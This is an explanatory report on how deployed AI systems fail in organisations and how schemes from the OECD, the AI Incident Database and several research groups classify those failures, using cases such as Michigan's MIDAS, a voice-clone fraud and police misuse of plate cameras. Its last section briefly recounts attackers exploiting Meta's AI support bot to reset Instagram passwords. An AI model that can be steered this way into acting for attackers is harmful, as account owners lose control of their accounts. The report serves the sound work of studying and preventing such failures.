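# How deployed AI systems fail in organisations, and how the failures are classified

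## What counts as a failure of a deployed AI system?

Organisations use AI systems to screen job applicants, check benefit claims for fraud, draft legal documents, drive vehicles and answer customers. An AI system, broadly defined, is software that produces predictions, text, recommendations or decisions from the data it receives. It is deployed once an organisation uses it on real cases, rather than only testing it on old records, and people act on its outputs or are affected by the results.

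A deployed AI system can get its own task wrong, its users can fail to check its output well enough, or someone can exploit it on purpose. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a case of the first kind. MIDAS, an algorithm that the state of Michigan used to detect benefit fraud, wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases. One claimant, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a bulletin of the public AI Incident Database (AIID), lists examples of the other two kinds from spring 2026. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reportedly filed an emergency bankruptcy motion containing AI-generated legal errors, and attackers reportedly used Meta's AI support bot to take over high-profile Instagram accounts.

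An organisation would want to respond differently to different failures, so researchers and public bodies have drawn up classification schemes, which are sets of categories with criteria for deciding where a given failure belongs. The schemes disagree, partly because their makers mean different things by "failure".

### The parties

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of an insurance company with a customer-service chatbot. OpenAI builds the chatbot for the insurer on its own language model, GPT-5. OpenAI is the provider, the organisation that develops a system and offers it under its own name (Hoffmann writes "developer"). The insurer is the deployer, because it uses the system under its own authority. The customers who type in questions are the users.

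Another party is the person affected, who may never have used the system. Brian Russell, for example, was affected by MIDAS, which the state used. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) calls this party the "AI subject", which can be an individual, a group, an organisation or society at large.

Which company is the provider and which is the deployer depends on the commercial arrangement. If a software firm buys access to GPT-5, uses it to build the insurance chatbot and sells the chatbot under its own brand, the firm is the chatbot's provider and OpenAI supplies a component. An insurer that commissions a chatbot and launches it under its own name is both provider and deployer.

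Record-keepers also define "deployer" differently. Allmendinger and colleagues follow the EU's AI Act, under which someone who uses a system privately is not a deployer. The AIID's editors apply the word to anyone who intentionally used the system in the event, including attackers. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that, for one incident at Meta, the AIID lists the hackers as deployers alongside the company whose system they exploited. Anyone who uses the AIID's labels to count incidents by deployer will therefore count businesses and attackers together.

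### Error, failure, harm and failed project

An error is a wrong output, such as an insurer's chatbot telling a customer that the policy covers flood damage when it does not. A failure occurs when the system does not do the job that people rely on it to do. The chatbot might still be serviceable if it gives one wrong answer in ten thousand, but not if it wrongly tells every customer in a flood zone that they are covered. How much error amounts to failure depends on the job and on who is checking.

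Harm means that someone is worse off. An error can lead to a failure, which can lead to harm, as may have happened when Google's Android earthquake alert system reportedly underestimated the 2023 Kahramanmaraş earthquake and did not send urgent warnings to millions of people. The underestimate was an error, and the missing warnings were a failure because the system is meant to warn people. It is much harder to establish whether particular people were harmed as a result.

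But harm also happens without any malfunction. Prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people in September 2026 over a romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 victims of at least NT$900 million, about US$28 million. As far as anyone has reported, the software worked. If "failure" referred only to the machine, this case would not count, and neither would most deliberate misuse. Writers who classify failures usually want to include such cases, so they consider the system, people and procedures together, and use "failure mode" for any way that a part of this whole can go wrong.

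Many organisations try out an AI system, find it disappointing and drop it before anyone depends on it. These failed projects lose money, perhaps a lot of it, but they are outside the scope of this report because no deployed system has failed.

Whether a failure counts depends on whether people were relying on the system, not on whether it was called a pilot. According to Raji and colleagues, New York's transport authority ran a trial of facial recognition with a reported error rate of 100%, and the programme went ahead anyway. On 9 November 2026, the first day of a passenger trial in Toyooka, Japan, a self-driving bus swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall. Nobody was hurt. The city called the service a demonstration, but tourists and residents were on board, and the AI Incident Database lists the crash as an incident.

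### Three definitions that do not quite work

Raji and colleagues needed a definition of "functionality" to study AI systems that do not work. They considered three and found each inadequate.

They took the first from the dictionary: fitness for the product's intended use. Their objection is that some intended uses are impossible. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that would infer criminality from a person's face. No plausible connection exists between the pixels and the thing they were supposed to predict, so no amount of engineering could make such a product fit for its purpose. One might reply that the definition still gives the right verdict here, since a criminality detector is plainly unfit for detecting criminals. What it misses is the difference between a product that needs repair and a task that nobody should have set. (Intended purpose also has a legal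 meaning, under the EU's AI Act, which bears on whether a use is out of scope.)

Another candidate definition, that a product works if it meets the vendor's performance claims, is unreliable because the vendor chooses the claims. If the insurance chatbot's provider promises that it will resolve 90% of enquiries without a human agent, the chatbot could meet that claim while misstating the terms of cover in many of them. The insurer still could not use it for the job. Conversely, a system that serves its deployer well would count as a failure if the vendor had promised perfection.

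Raji and colleagues reject the remaining definition, a failure to meet stakeholders' expectations, as too broad. Customers may expect the insurer not to keep transcripts of their chats, and call-centre staff may expect to keep their jobs. These expectations are serious, but a chatbot has not malfunctioned just because they go unmet. A definition that includes them cannot separate questions of performance from the wider ethics of AI.

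Raji and colleagues had no definition of failure, so they worked from cases. They started with a repository of more than 800, kept 283 from 2012 to 2021, tagged each with the element or cause that had gone wrong, and merged the tags into categories over a series of meetings. This let them begin, but it only partly avoided the problem of having no definition. To be kept, a case had to involve technology that someone claimed was AI or data-driven, and the reported harm had to be due to a failure of that technology, so someone had to recognise failures before the term was defined.

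*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the AIID editors' working definition of failure, which is a system producing, omitting or executing something harmful, contrary to its intended task or to reasonable expectations. This combines the dictionary's test with the stakeholders' test and uses the word "reasonable" to limit the second. Because the definition requires harm, it excludes failures that hurt no one.

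Defining failure by what people rely on a system to do, as above, also has a weakness, because people rely on systems for purposes that no provider ever offered them for. Classification schemes are meant to settle disputes such as whether a bad outcome from that kind of use is a failure of the system or of the person who chose to use it that way.

### Incidents and hazards

The bodies that keep records have mostly gone round the difficulty by starting from harm. The most widely used definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, count an event, or a run of events, as an AI incident when harm results, directly or indirectly, from the development of an AI system, from its use or from its malfunction. Four kinds of harm qualify:

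- injury or harm to people's health, including mental health
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to any of these. A near miss therefore counts as a hazard.

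According to the notes attached to these definitions, "use" includes use outside the intended purpose and misuse, whether intentional or not. Harm to property includes financial losses and damage to an organisation's reputation, so a company's own chatbot can cause it harm of this kind. An incident can arise from a system's development, use or malfunction, and the system need not have been deployed. Training a model on protected material, for example, can be an incident before anyone has used the model. The OECD's category is wider than the failure of deployed systems because it includes harm from systems that worked and from systems not yet in service. It is also narrower in one respect, since a system can fail for months without leading to any of the listed harms.

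*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares several definitions that separate incidents from hazards and finds that they disagree about harm that never materialised. The OECD and the EU's AI Act define incidents by harm that occurred. The AIID also counts "near harm", but its editors require that something independent of the system prevented the damage. When a robot moves dangerously, the event is near harm if a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. The AIID's "issue" is roughly the OECD's "hazard" without the near misses.

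Applied to the insurance chatbot, the two sets of rules give these results.

| Event | OECD definitions | AIID editorial rules |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot misstates a policy and nobody relies on the answer | Hazard, if harm was plausible | Usually an issue or a product error |
| The chatbot's own filter blocks the wrong answer | Hazard at most | Usually not near harm |
| A customer is about to cancel other cover because of the answer, and a call-centre worker steps in | Hazard (near miss) | Incident (near harm) |
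| The customer cancels the other cover and bears an uninsured loss | Incident | Incident |

### The public incident collections

Most of what outsiders know about failures of deployed AI systems comes from three public collections. All three rely heavily on press coverage, so their totals do not show how often systems fail.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened in November 2020 and belongs to a nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone may submit a report, such as a news article, a court filing or a regulator's notice. Editors then decide whether it describes a specific event, whether an identifiable AI system helped to cause that event, whether there was harm or near harm, and whether the evidence is adequate. To judge causation, they ask whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the system. An event that passes gets a numbered record, and later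 articles or lawsuits about it go under the same number. The editors record allegations without judging whether they are true.

By mid-November 2026 the numbering had reached at least 1828. This only approximates the number of records, because editors retire a number when they merge duplicates. It is an even less accurate count of harms, because one record can cover many victims, as with the Taiwanese scam and its 20,000 alleged victims.

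The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository began as a spreadsheet to which journalism professionals contributed cases. It also takes submissions from the public. Its definition of an incident, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, covers events that cause or potentially cause harm and that become public, so a failure that a company keeps to itself does not count, however severe. The repository held a little over 800 cases when Raji and colleagues drew on it. For September 2026, Allmendinger and colleagues give only a combined figure of 2,872 incidents since 2016 from the AIID and AIAAIC. Given the size of the AIID, AIAAIC must account for at least a thousand that the AIID lacks.

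The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects its records automatically. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the procedure used since November 2024. Event Registry, a news-tracking service, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those that report the same event. For groups tagged with AI topics, a small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incident, hazard or unrelated. The models then label each article separately, and the event takes the majority label. For example, if two of three articles about an event first labelled an incident describe only a hazard, the event is relabelled a hazard. Another model writes the summary, names the type of harm and looks for duplicates. The OECD puts the number of records added each day at around 10 in one place on the page and at 30 in another.

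In early December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* showed about 19,565 incidents and hazards. Some of these do not describe anything that went wrong in an organisation. One entry for 2 December covers a set of interviews in which Elon Musk warned that AI might destroy humanity. The monitor's software labelled it a hazard on the grounds that the danger was plausible.

In September, Allmendinger and colleagues screened the monitor's records for actual harm to which an AI system had contributed, and merged duplicates across all three collections. This left 9,001 incidents, with 2,872 from the other two collections and 6,129 more from the monitor. Three months later, the monitor alone displayed more than twice as many.

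## Which classification schemes exist, and what does each sort by?

In 2024 Işık, Joshi and Goutas published a scheme in the *Harvard Business Review* that divides the risks of generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or video) into misuse, misapplication, misrepresentation and misadventure. Bailey, in *4 Types of Gen AI Risk and How to Mitigate Them*, quotes the scheme's two criteria: intent, which separates deliberate malpractice from accidents, and usage, which separates creating content with a generative tool from consuming content that other people may have made with one.

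Işık and Joshi teach at the business school IMD, and IMD's *Mitigating against four types of GenAI risk* (2024) gives their definitions. Misuse is the unethical or illegal exploitation of generative AI for harmful purposes such as scams. Misapplication begins with hallucination, the production of plausible but false output, and becomes a problem when users depend on that output improperly. Misrepresentation means using and spreading AI output from a third party on purpose, despite doubts about its credibility or authenticity. Misadventure means consuming or sharing such content without knowing that it is inauthentic. Together the criteria and definitions imply this grid:

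| | Creating content with AI | Consuming AI content from others |
|---|---|---|
| **Deliberate** | Misuse | Misrepresentation |
| **Accidental** | Misapplication | Misadventure |

The scheme combines two criteria with two values each, so its four types can be derived without collecting incidents. A manager can learn it in a minute, but applying it is harder. If a lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents and files the invented ones it returns, the lawyer has both created and consumed the content, though the definitions point to misapplication. If the lawyer instead gives the draft to a colleague, who files it without knowing that a chatbot wrote it, the colleague's mistake is misadventure, even though the court receives the same false citations.

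IMD does not use its own scheme consistently. The scheme classes misapplication as accidental, but IMD recommends checks that can detect "deliberate misapplications".

The grid also leaves out many failures of deployed systems, because it covers only generated content. Michigan's MIDAS algorithm flagged people for fraud, and a self-driving bus in Toyooka hit a wall. Neither event involved anyone creating or consuming content in the grid's sense.

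### The voice-clone fraud of 2019

A well-known fraud shows how the grid classifies a single event. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO’s Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019), the chief executive of a British energy firm took a call in March 2019 from someone who sounded like his boss, the head of the German parent company. The caller told him to send €220,000 (about $243,000) to a Hungarian supplier within the hour. He recognised the voice's slight German accent and melody, and paid.

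The fraudsters rang again to say that the parent company had sent a reimbursement, and then a third time to ask for another payment. By then the executive had noticed that no reimbursement had arrived and that the call came from an Austrian number, so he refused. The first payment went from Hungary to Mexico and then elsewhere. The firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, covered the whole claim, and investigators identified no suspects.

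The fraud was both misuse by the fraudsters, who deliberately created a false voice, and misadventure by the executive, who acted on the voice without knowing it was false. The grid sorts each person's part in an event, so anyone who uses it to count events has to decide first whose part to count. *The 4 Types of AI Risk*, a summary of the scheme by the events company AI, Data & Analytics Network, gives the energy firm as its example of misadventure. Its example of misuse is the impersonation of trusted people with synthetic voices and images, which is the same kind of fraud described from the fraudsters' side.

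The cell that the executive's case falls into also depends on his state of mind. If he had made the second payment in spite of his suspicions, he would have been using third-party content "despite doubts", which comes close to the definition of misrepresentation, even though he would still have been the victim.

There is some doubt about whether AI was involved. Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at Euler Hermes, believed that the callers used commercial voice-generating software, and found that such a product could reproduce his own voice convincingly, which shows that the method was feasible. The Wall Street Journal also describes stitching together recorded voice samples as a possible technique. If the caller was simply a good mimic, the firm's loss was the same, but the fraud does not belong in any scheme for AI failures.

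### Other meanings of the four words

The four words are ordinary English, and other writers use them for different things.

"Misuse" is the most troublesome term because its meaning varies between sources. Hoffmann uses it only when the user intends harm and the provider does not. The OECD's notes on its definition of an incident include unintentional misuse. Raji and colleagues use the word when discussing police officers who put unsuitable photographs into facial recognition systems, which they can do without malice. In automation research, misuse means trusting a machine too much, which is closer to what Işık and her co-authors call misapplication.

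In plain usage, "misapplication" means using a tool for the wrong job, which overlaps with the grid's sense only by chance. A tool can be used for the wrong job without producing false output, as when staff translate contracts with a program against the provider's instructions and the translations are accurate. A tool can also produce false output when doing the very job the provider sells it for.

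"Misrepresentation" means different things in different schemes. Raji and colleagues use "misrepresented capabilities" in roughly the ordinary sense of an overstated claim, for selling a product for a purpose that the seller knows it cannot reliably serve. In the grid, misrepresentation means passing on doubtful content, whether or not a vendor has claimed anything. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for AI portraying groups of people unfairly.

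In the grid, "misadventure" means a person's error, though the word could also suggest a machine breaking down. For example, the cloned voice at the energy firm did damage because it was convincing.

Four plainer terms avoid these clashes. Deliberate misuse is using a system with intent to cause harm or gain unlawfully. Out-of-scope use is using a system outside the provider's intended purpose, but without intent to harm. An overstated output is an output, or a claim about what a system can do, that someone presents as more certain, accurate or capable than the evidence supports. An unintended failure is one that nobody sought, caused by design, data, implementation or changed conditions.

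Sidhu and colleagues distinguish schemes that sort incidents by cause from schemes that sort them by the resulting harm. They point out that a record-keeper can use several schemes at once to answer different questions. Stackpole's *Where to look for generative AI risks* sorts risks by who can manage them, separating those embedded in the technology from those an organisation enacts in deploying it. Nearly all the schemes below sort by cause, but they differ in where they locate it.

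### Too much trust and too little

The oldest scheme dates from 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley reviewed theoretical and experimental work on how people deal with automation and grouped it under use, misuse, disuse and abuse. The scheme sorts by how people relate to the machine.

*Use* is the neutral term for operators choosing to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance, or accepting what the machine does with less checking than its error rate calls for. It leads people to stop monitoring properly or to make biased decisions. Their workload, the machine's reliability and the visibility of its current state all affect how well they monitor.

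*Disuse* is neglect of automation that would have helped, and Parasuraman and Riley trace it largely to false alarms. Even good alarms can have this effect when faults are rare. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in 1,000, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also sounds on 5% of flights without one. Over 100,000 flights it sounds correctly 99 times and falsely 4,995 times, so about 98% of the alarms are false. A crew that ignores the alarm is responding sensibly to its experience, but will also ignore the alarm when the fault is real. The designers erred by setting the trade-off between false alarms and missed faults without considering how rare the fault is.

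*Abuse* occurs when designers or managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on the people who remain, who are left to do whatever the machine doesn't. Abuse can cause the other problems. If a manager has software screen benefit claims and gives a clerk 500 recommendations an hour to approve, the manager has abused automation, and the clerk who approves them all has misused it.

Later researchers kept the vocabulary. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a US Army report, uses "misuse" for relying too heavily on automated aids and "disuse" for relying on them too little. Someone trained in this tradition and a fraud investigator could therefore agree that a company has a "misuse problem" but mean different events.

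The scheme has no category for criminals or exaggerated sales claims, and it was never meant to diagnose faults in the machine itself. Its lasting advantage is that it includes disuse, which none of the later schemes names as a category. Incident collections are a poor source of examples of disuse, because a correct warning that everyone ignored may never appear in a story about AI.

### Looking for the fault in the system

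Raji and colleagues started from the opposite side, concentrating on how the product itself was connected to the harm. Their 283 cases yielded ten subtypes in four groups, which roughly follow a product's life from the choice of task to the sales pitch:

- **Impossible tasks** are conceptually impossible, like reading criminality from a face, or practically impossible for want of data. Predicting crime needs accurate records of where and when crimes occur, and uneven reporting and policing mean that no such records exist.
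- **Engineering failures** comprise bad design, bad implementation and missing safety features. Idaho's formula for setting disability assistance is an implementation failure, because its builders had to discard two-thirds of their historical records as faulty and built it on the remainder.
- **Post-deployment failures** comprise poor robustness to new conditions, attacks by people who want the model to fail, and interactions that the designers did not anticipate.
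- **Communication failures** comprise falsified or overstated capabilities and misrepresented capabilities. ScaleFactor, a start-up, sold AI that would supposedly replace accountants while dozens of accountants did most of the work by hand.

A product can belong to more than one group. IBM's Watson is listed under practically impossible tasks, because American health records are too fragmented for some of what it was meant to do, and under misrepresented capabilities, because of how IBM promoted it. Raji and colleagues say that communication failures often accompany other kinds, which is plausible because a vendor whose product works has less reason to exaggerate.

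Every case had to involve a failure of the technology, so the scheme excludes crimes in which the software works as intended, such as using a cloned voice to fool a bank manager. It does cover attacks in which an adversary deliberately makes a model fail, such as fooling a bank's voice recognition.

*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) scheme, which uses three linked lists to sort incidents by the system's purpose, the technology it used, and the technical fault that led to the harm. News reports usually make the purpose clear but seldom describe the technology or the fault, so the scheme includes a procedure for inferring them.

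Suppose a newspaper reports a harmful mistranslation. An annotator labels the goal as translation and retrieves earlier incidents in the AIID with the same label. From the technologies in those incidents and what specialists know about translation systems, the annotator infers which technology was probably involved. The annotator then narrows the search to incidents with a similar goal and technology, and uses their recorded faults to suggest likely causes. The annotator tags each label "known" if it is almost certain or "potential" if it is only probable, attaches the passage that supports it, and can add a comment explaining the choice.

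The faults listed on the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page include distributional bias, generalisation failure and concept drift, and annotators can add others. Generalisation failure occurs when a system does badly on cases unlike those it learned from. Concept drift occurs when the relation a model learned between its inputs and the right answers no longer holds.

Pittaras and McGregor developed the scheme by having machine learning and safety specialists with doctoral-level training label incidents in batches, revising the categories as they went. After 41 incidents, they had an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident, and slightly more than half of all labels were marked only as "potential". They were right to mark this uncertainty, but the procedure uses old labels to guide new ones. If annotators wrongly blame a limited dataset for several early translation incidents, whoever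 labels the next one will see the same cause suggested.

Sidhu and colleagues note that a fixed set of technical categories goes out of date as the technology changes, but that continual revision makes records from different years hard to compare. GMF uses an open list, which can be kept current but makes such comparisons harder. It has no label for a user's intention, so a fraud and an innocent mistake that involve the same technical weakness can receive the same failure cause.

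### Asking who caused it, and whether they meant to

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere took intention as one of their criteria. The causal scheme of Slattery and colleagues gives each risk one value under each of three headings:

- **Entity:** a human caused it, an AI system caused it, or the cause was an interaction or unclear.
- **Intent:** it was an expected result of pursuing a goal, an unexpected result, or the source does not specify.
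- **Timing:** it arose before deployment, after deployment, or across both stages or at an unspecified time.

Slattery and colleagues based the scheme on existing classifications of AI risks. After several updates, their search had found 74 documents containing 1,725 risks. They applied an earlier causal scheme to these risks and revised it until it fit them, a method known as best-fit framework synthesis. They could code 1,480 of the risks. Most of the others were too vague or were not really risks, such as an entry that read only "Governance - Regulation".

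The AI Incident Database now applies the same headings to past events. It labels the voice-clone fraud as human, intentional and post-deployment. Recording only the main cause avoids the grid's double answer, but the labels omit the executive's mistake.

"Intentional" is also broader here than in everyday speech, because it covers any expected outcome of pursuing a goal, whether or not there was malice. An employer who introduces scheduling software knowing that some staff will lose shifts has intended that loss by this definition, even if the employer regrets it.

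The entity heading is harder to apply. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page attributes a risk to humans when they choose poor training data, and to AI when the system's own decisions or actions cause it. A hiring tool that rejects women because its makers trained it on biased data fits both descriptions. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that this division simplifies cases in which humans and AI cause the harm together.

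Three headings with three values allow only 27 combinations, and most incidents after deployment fall into a few of them. MIDAS would probably count as AI, unintentional and post-deployment. So would a chatbot that invents legal precedents, if the annotator treats the chatbot as the main cause and the lawyer as secondary. An organisation that wanted to prevent either would need to know far more than those three words. (A companion scheme by the same team sorts risks into seven domains, mostly by type of hazard or harm. One of them, "Malicious actors & misuse", is really about who acts.)

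Hoffmann also sorts first by intent, then by where the intention or fault lies. Among intentional harms, *harm by design* means the developer built the system to do harm, as with apps that make fake nude pictures. *AI misuse* means only the user intended harm, and *attacks on AI systems* means an outsider did. Among unintentional harms, *AI failures* are errors, malfunctions and bias in the system, and *failures of human oversight* are breakdowns in how people and the system work together. *Integration harm* comes from putting a working system into a setting where it does damage. For example, Starbucks used an algorithm that matched shifts to expected customer numbers as designed, but workers got unpredictable hours at short notice.

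For more than 200 AIID incidents, analysts at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology reconstructed the "chain of harm", the series of events leading from the system's deployment to the damage. Hoffmann derived the six categories of mechanism from patterns that recurred in these chains. The original incidents were not a random sample, and the database had since grown by more than half, so she then checked the categories on 200 incidents chosen at random. This is better evidence that the scheme fits the AIID than most rival schemes have, but it does not show that the scheme fits failures that never reach the press.

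Researchers can classify the same failure differently depending on which part of it they examine, as happened with an English-language test in Britain. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran the test, used voice recognition to detect people who had taken it for someone else. The software marked 97% of tests as suspicious. ETS declared 58% of 58,459 tests invalid, and the government began cancelling visas. Raji and colleagues treat this as a design failure, because the system did not protect people who had not cheated. Hoffmann treats it as a failure of human oversight, because two ETS employees had to agree before a test was declared invalid, and reviewers kept confirming results that should have looked absurd.

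Both accounts fit the facts. Raji and colleagues were looking for faults in the product, while a chain of harm also includes the people who were supposed to catch the software's mistakes. Hoffmann's scheme could record both accounts, since it allows several mechanisms in one incident.

Her boundary between intended and unintended harm is less reliable. Hoffmann acknowledges that intent is a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard in the middle, and that outsiders rarely know what a company's decision-makers foresaw. She therefore counts borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. This rule is reasonable, but if a company knew about the harm and left no record of knowing, the case will be classified as integration harm. Evidence is also a problem in separating AI misuse from harm by design. The fraud against the energy firm was AI misuse if the fraudsters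 used ordinary commercial software, as Kirsch believed, but harm by design if someone had built the voice cloner for fraud.

### Adding the user to the list of faults

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, found that a list of engineering faults was not enough for generative systems. They combined the AIID with the AIAAIC Repository and selected 499 incidents involving generative AI. For their first list of failure modes they adapted the categories of Raji and colleagues, and they used the MIT causal headings to think of others. Many of the incidents turned out to concern how people used a system, so they added categories for use. The finished scheme has 14 failure modes, in four groups according to the stage at which each arises:

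- **Design:** problematic collection and use of data, poor-quality training data, and heavy demands on resources.
- **Development and evaluation:** hallucination, failure of commonsense reasoning, failure of safety guardrails, failure to comply with contextual norms (producing gibberish, for example), and weak resistance to prompts written to make the system misbehave.
- **Release:** lack of transparency about what the model can and cannot do, and failure to anticipate a plausible use.
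- **Use:** undisclosed or unwelcome use, contested use, improper use, and malicious use.

Two of the researchers trained together on a tenth of the incidents, then coded the rest separately and met to settle every disagreement. They recorded every failure mode that applied. When a lawyer submitted invented precedents to a court, for example, they recorded both hallucination by the system and improper use by the lawyer, who should have checked. That seems accurate to me, and it avoids arguing over which was the "real" cause.

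The use group separates acts that other schemes combine. Malicious use requires a bad actor, and Li and colleagues include frauds that use a cloned voice to impersonate an executive. Improper use means giving a system work that needs a professional licence or falls under industry standards, without reviewing the result. Undisclosed or unwelcome use means passing off AI work where others expected human effort, as when students cheat. In contested use, nobody can establish whether AI was used, as when a teacher wrongly accuses a student of using it.

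The scheme still splits out-of-scope use between two categories. It classes an episode as unanticipated use, under release, if the provider should have foreseen what people would do with the system, and as improper use, under the user, if a professional should have known better. Coders therefore have to judge who was at fault, and two who agree on every fact could still choose different labels.

In *How Does AI Fail Us?*, Zhan, Sun and Miranda (2023) tried to cover all kinds of AI. They analysed 466 incidents from 2013 to 2023 using grounded theory, which builds categories from the material instead of starting with a list. They used a computational version, in which software finds patterns across more text than a few researchers could compare by hand. They identified six failure modes: artifact malfunction, artifact misuse, algorithmic bias, agency oversight, situational unresponsiveness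 and value misalignment.

Zhan and colleagues describe incidents as products of algorithms, human agents and situations, and the modes seem to follow that division. They also relate each mode to the type of task the AI performs, which few other schemes do. The names alone are not enough to classify a hard case, because "oversight" can mean supervision or a lapse in it, and "artifact misuse" could cover fraud, an employee's use of a tool outside its intended purpose, or both.

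### Which schemes have a place for which failures

Of the four kinds, the schemes cover unintended failure best, because most of these writers set out to explain why systems go wrong. Schemes that use intent as a criterion have a clear place for deliberate misuse. Out-of-scope use tends to fall under a category made for something else. Only two schemes, those of Raji and colleagues and of Li and colleagues, have a category for misleading people about what a system can do. In the table, "partly" means a category covers some cases of the kind but was not made for it. The entries for Zhan and colleagues are based on the names of their modes.

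| Scheme | Deliberate misuse | Out-of-scope use | Overstated output or ability | Unintended failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Işık, Joshi and Goutas | Misuse | Partly: misapplication | Partly: misapplication, misrepresentation | Partly: misapplication, for hallucination only |
| Parasuraman and Riley | None | None | None | Partly: abuse, for poor division of work between people and machines |
| Raji and colleagues | Partly: adversarial attacks | Partly: unanticipated interactions | Falsified or overstated capabilities; misrepresented capabilities | Engineering failures; robustness issues |
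| Pittaras and McGregor | None | None | Partly: technical causes of false output | Technical failure causes |
| Slattery and colleagues (causal scheme) | Human, intentional | Partly: human, unintentional | None | AI or human, unintentional |
| Hoffmann | AI misuse; attacks; harm by design | Partly: integration harm | Partly: AI failures, for false output | AI failures; failures of human oversight; integration harm |
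| Li and colleagues | Malicious use | Partly: unanticipated use, improper use | Hallucination; lack of transparency about capabilities | Design, development and evaluation modes |
| Zhan and colleagues | Partly: artifact misuse | Partly: artifact misuse | None | Artifact malfunction; algorithmic bias; situational unresponsiveness |

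## When is a failure deliberate misuse?

Whether a failure is deliberate misuse depends on the user's purpose, which is often obvious, as with a stalker or a thief. The difficult cases involve organisations that did not want to hurt anyone but had good reason to expect they would.

### Who meant harm

Hoffmann sorts intentional harm by who intends it. In harm by design it is the developer, in AI misuse it is only the user, and in an attack it is someone who interferes with the system from outside. The distinction matters because different people can prevent each kind. A government can ban apps that make fake nude pictures without losing anything of value, but it could not sensibly ban a general-purpose chatbot because some customers write scam emails with it. The chatbot's provider can try to block those requests, but Hoffmann points out that a model lacks the context to detect malicious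 intent. Safeguards against scam emails will probably block some honest emails too.

Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, does not use this test. His "Misuse" category covers unintended, unethical and malicious uses. It includes deepfakes, attacks on chatbots and "shadow AI", which usually means staff using tools that their employer has not approved. He put 81 of 133 incidents in this category. All 133 fitted his scheme, which is easy to achieve with categories this broad. A manager told of ten cases of "misuse" in this sense would not know whether to call the police, repair the software or talk to the staff.

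Harmful intent does not by itself show that anything failed. Hoffmann's examples of harm by design include military targeting systems, which armies may use lawfully against combatants. They also include the search algorithms of Naver, Coupang and Amazon India, online marketplaces accused of rigging results to favour their own products. If the accusations are true, rivals lost sales, but the algorithms did what their owners wanted, so the companies would not have logged an AI failure.

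Most organisations do not intend to harm anyone with their AI. They encounter deliberate misuse when an insider abuses an AI tool, or when an outsider attacks their AI system or uses a different one to defraud them.

### Insiders who abuse a sanctioned tool

In August 2026 a Kentucky police officer was under arrest, accused of using Flock Safety's licence plate cameras more than 2,000 times to track his ex-girlfriend. *Police officer arrested after tracking ex-girlfriend on Flock camera system* (Morales, 2026) describes the case as the latest in a string of arrests and resignations over alleged abuse of the cameras. *Officer allegedly used Flock license plate cameras to track boyfriend's ex-wife* (ABC News, 2026) covers another arrest that month, in North Carolina. *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (Ingraham, 2026) counts dozens of reported cases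 in recent years. Ingraham writes for the Institute for Justice, an advocacy group, and the reported cases may not have led to convictions.

The cameras rely on software that reads number plates from images, which meets the broad definition of an AI system used here. The officers allegedly abused the searchable record that the software produces, so one could call this abuse of a database rather than of AI. But the system seems to pass the AIID's test of whether it made a difference, because a jealous officer could hardly have followed someone's car 2,000 times without it.

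Under Hoffmann's test, these cases are AI misuse because only the user meant harm. The software may have worked perfectly. An officer looking for a former partner can run the same search as one looking for a stolen car, so a password check will not stop him. His department would have to require a reason for each search and look for odd patterns, such as one person repeatedly looking up the same plate.

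The category also depends on the officer's motive. If he had looked up a neighbour's new car out of curiosity, he would have broken the rules without meaning harm, and the search would be out-of-scope use.

### Outsiders who attack a deployed system

Most of the attacks on AI systems that Hoffmann found in the AIID were harmless experiments by security researchers. The takeover of Instagram accounts in spring 2026 better shows how an attack can harm an organisation and its customers.

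In March 2026, Meta expanded its AI customer support across Facebook and Instagram, including help for people locked out of their accounts. Meta advertised "solutions, not just suggestions", according to Computing's *Meta AI flaw allowed hackers to seize Instagram accounts, company confirms*. From 17 April, attackers used the support system to reset the passwords of accounts they did not own. Meta did not discover this until 31 May.

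SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* reports that 20,225 people were potentially affected. This is an upper limit, because some of them may have reset their own passwords. The attackers reached the accounts of the Obama White House, the retailer Sephora and a senior member of the US Space Force. Allmendinger and colleagues quote reports that some accounts were offered for sale and that others displayed pro-Iranian messages.

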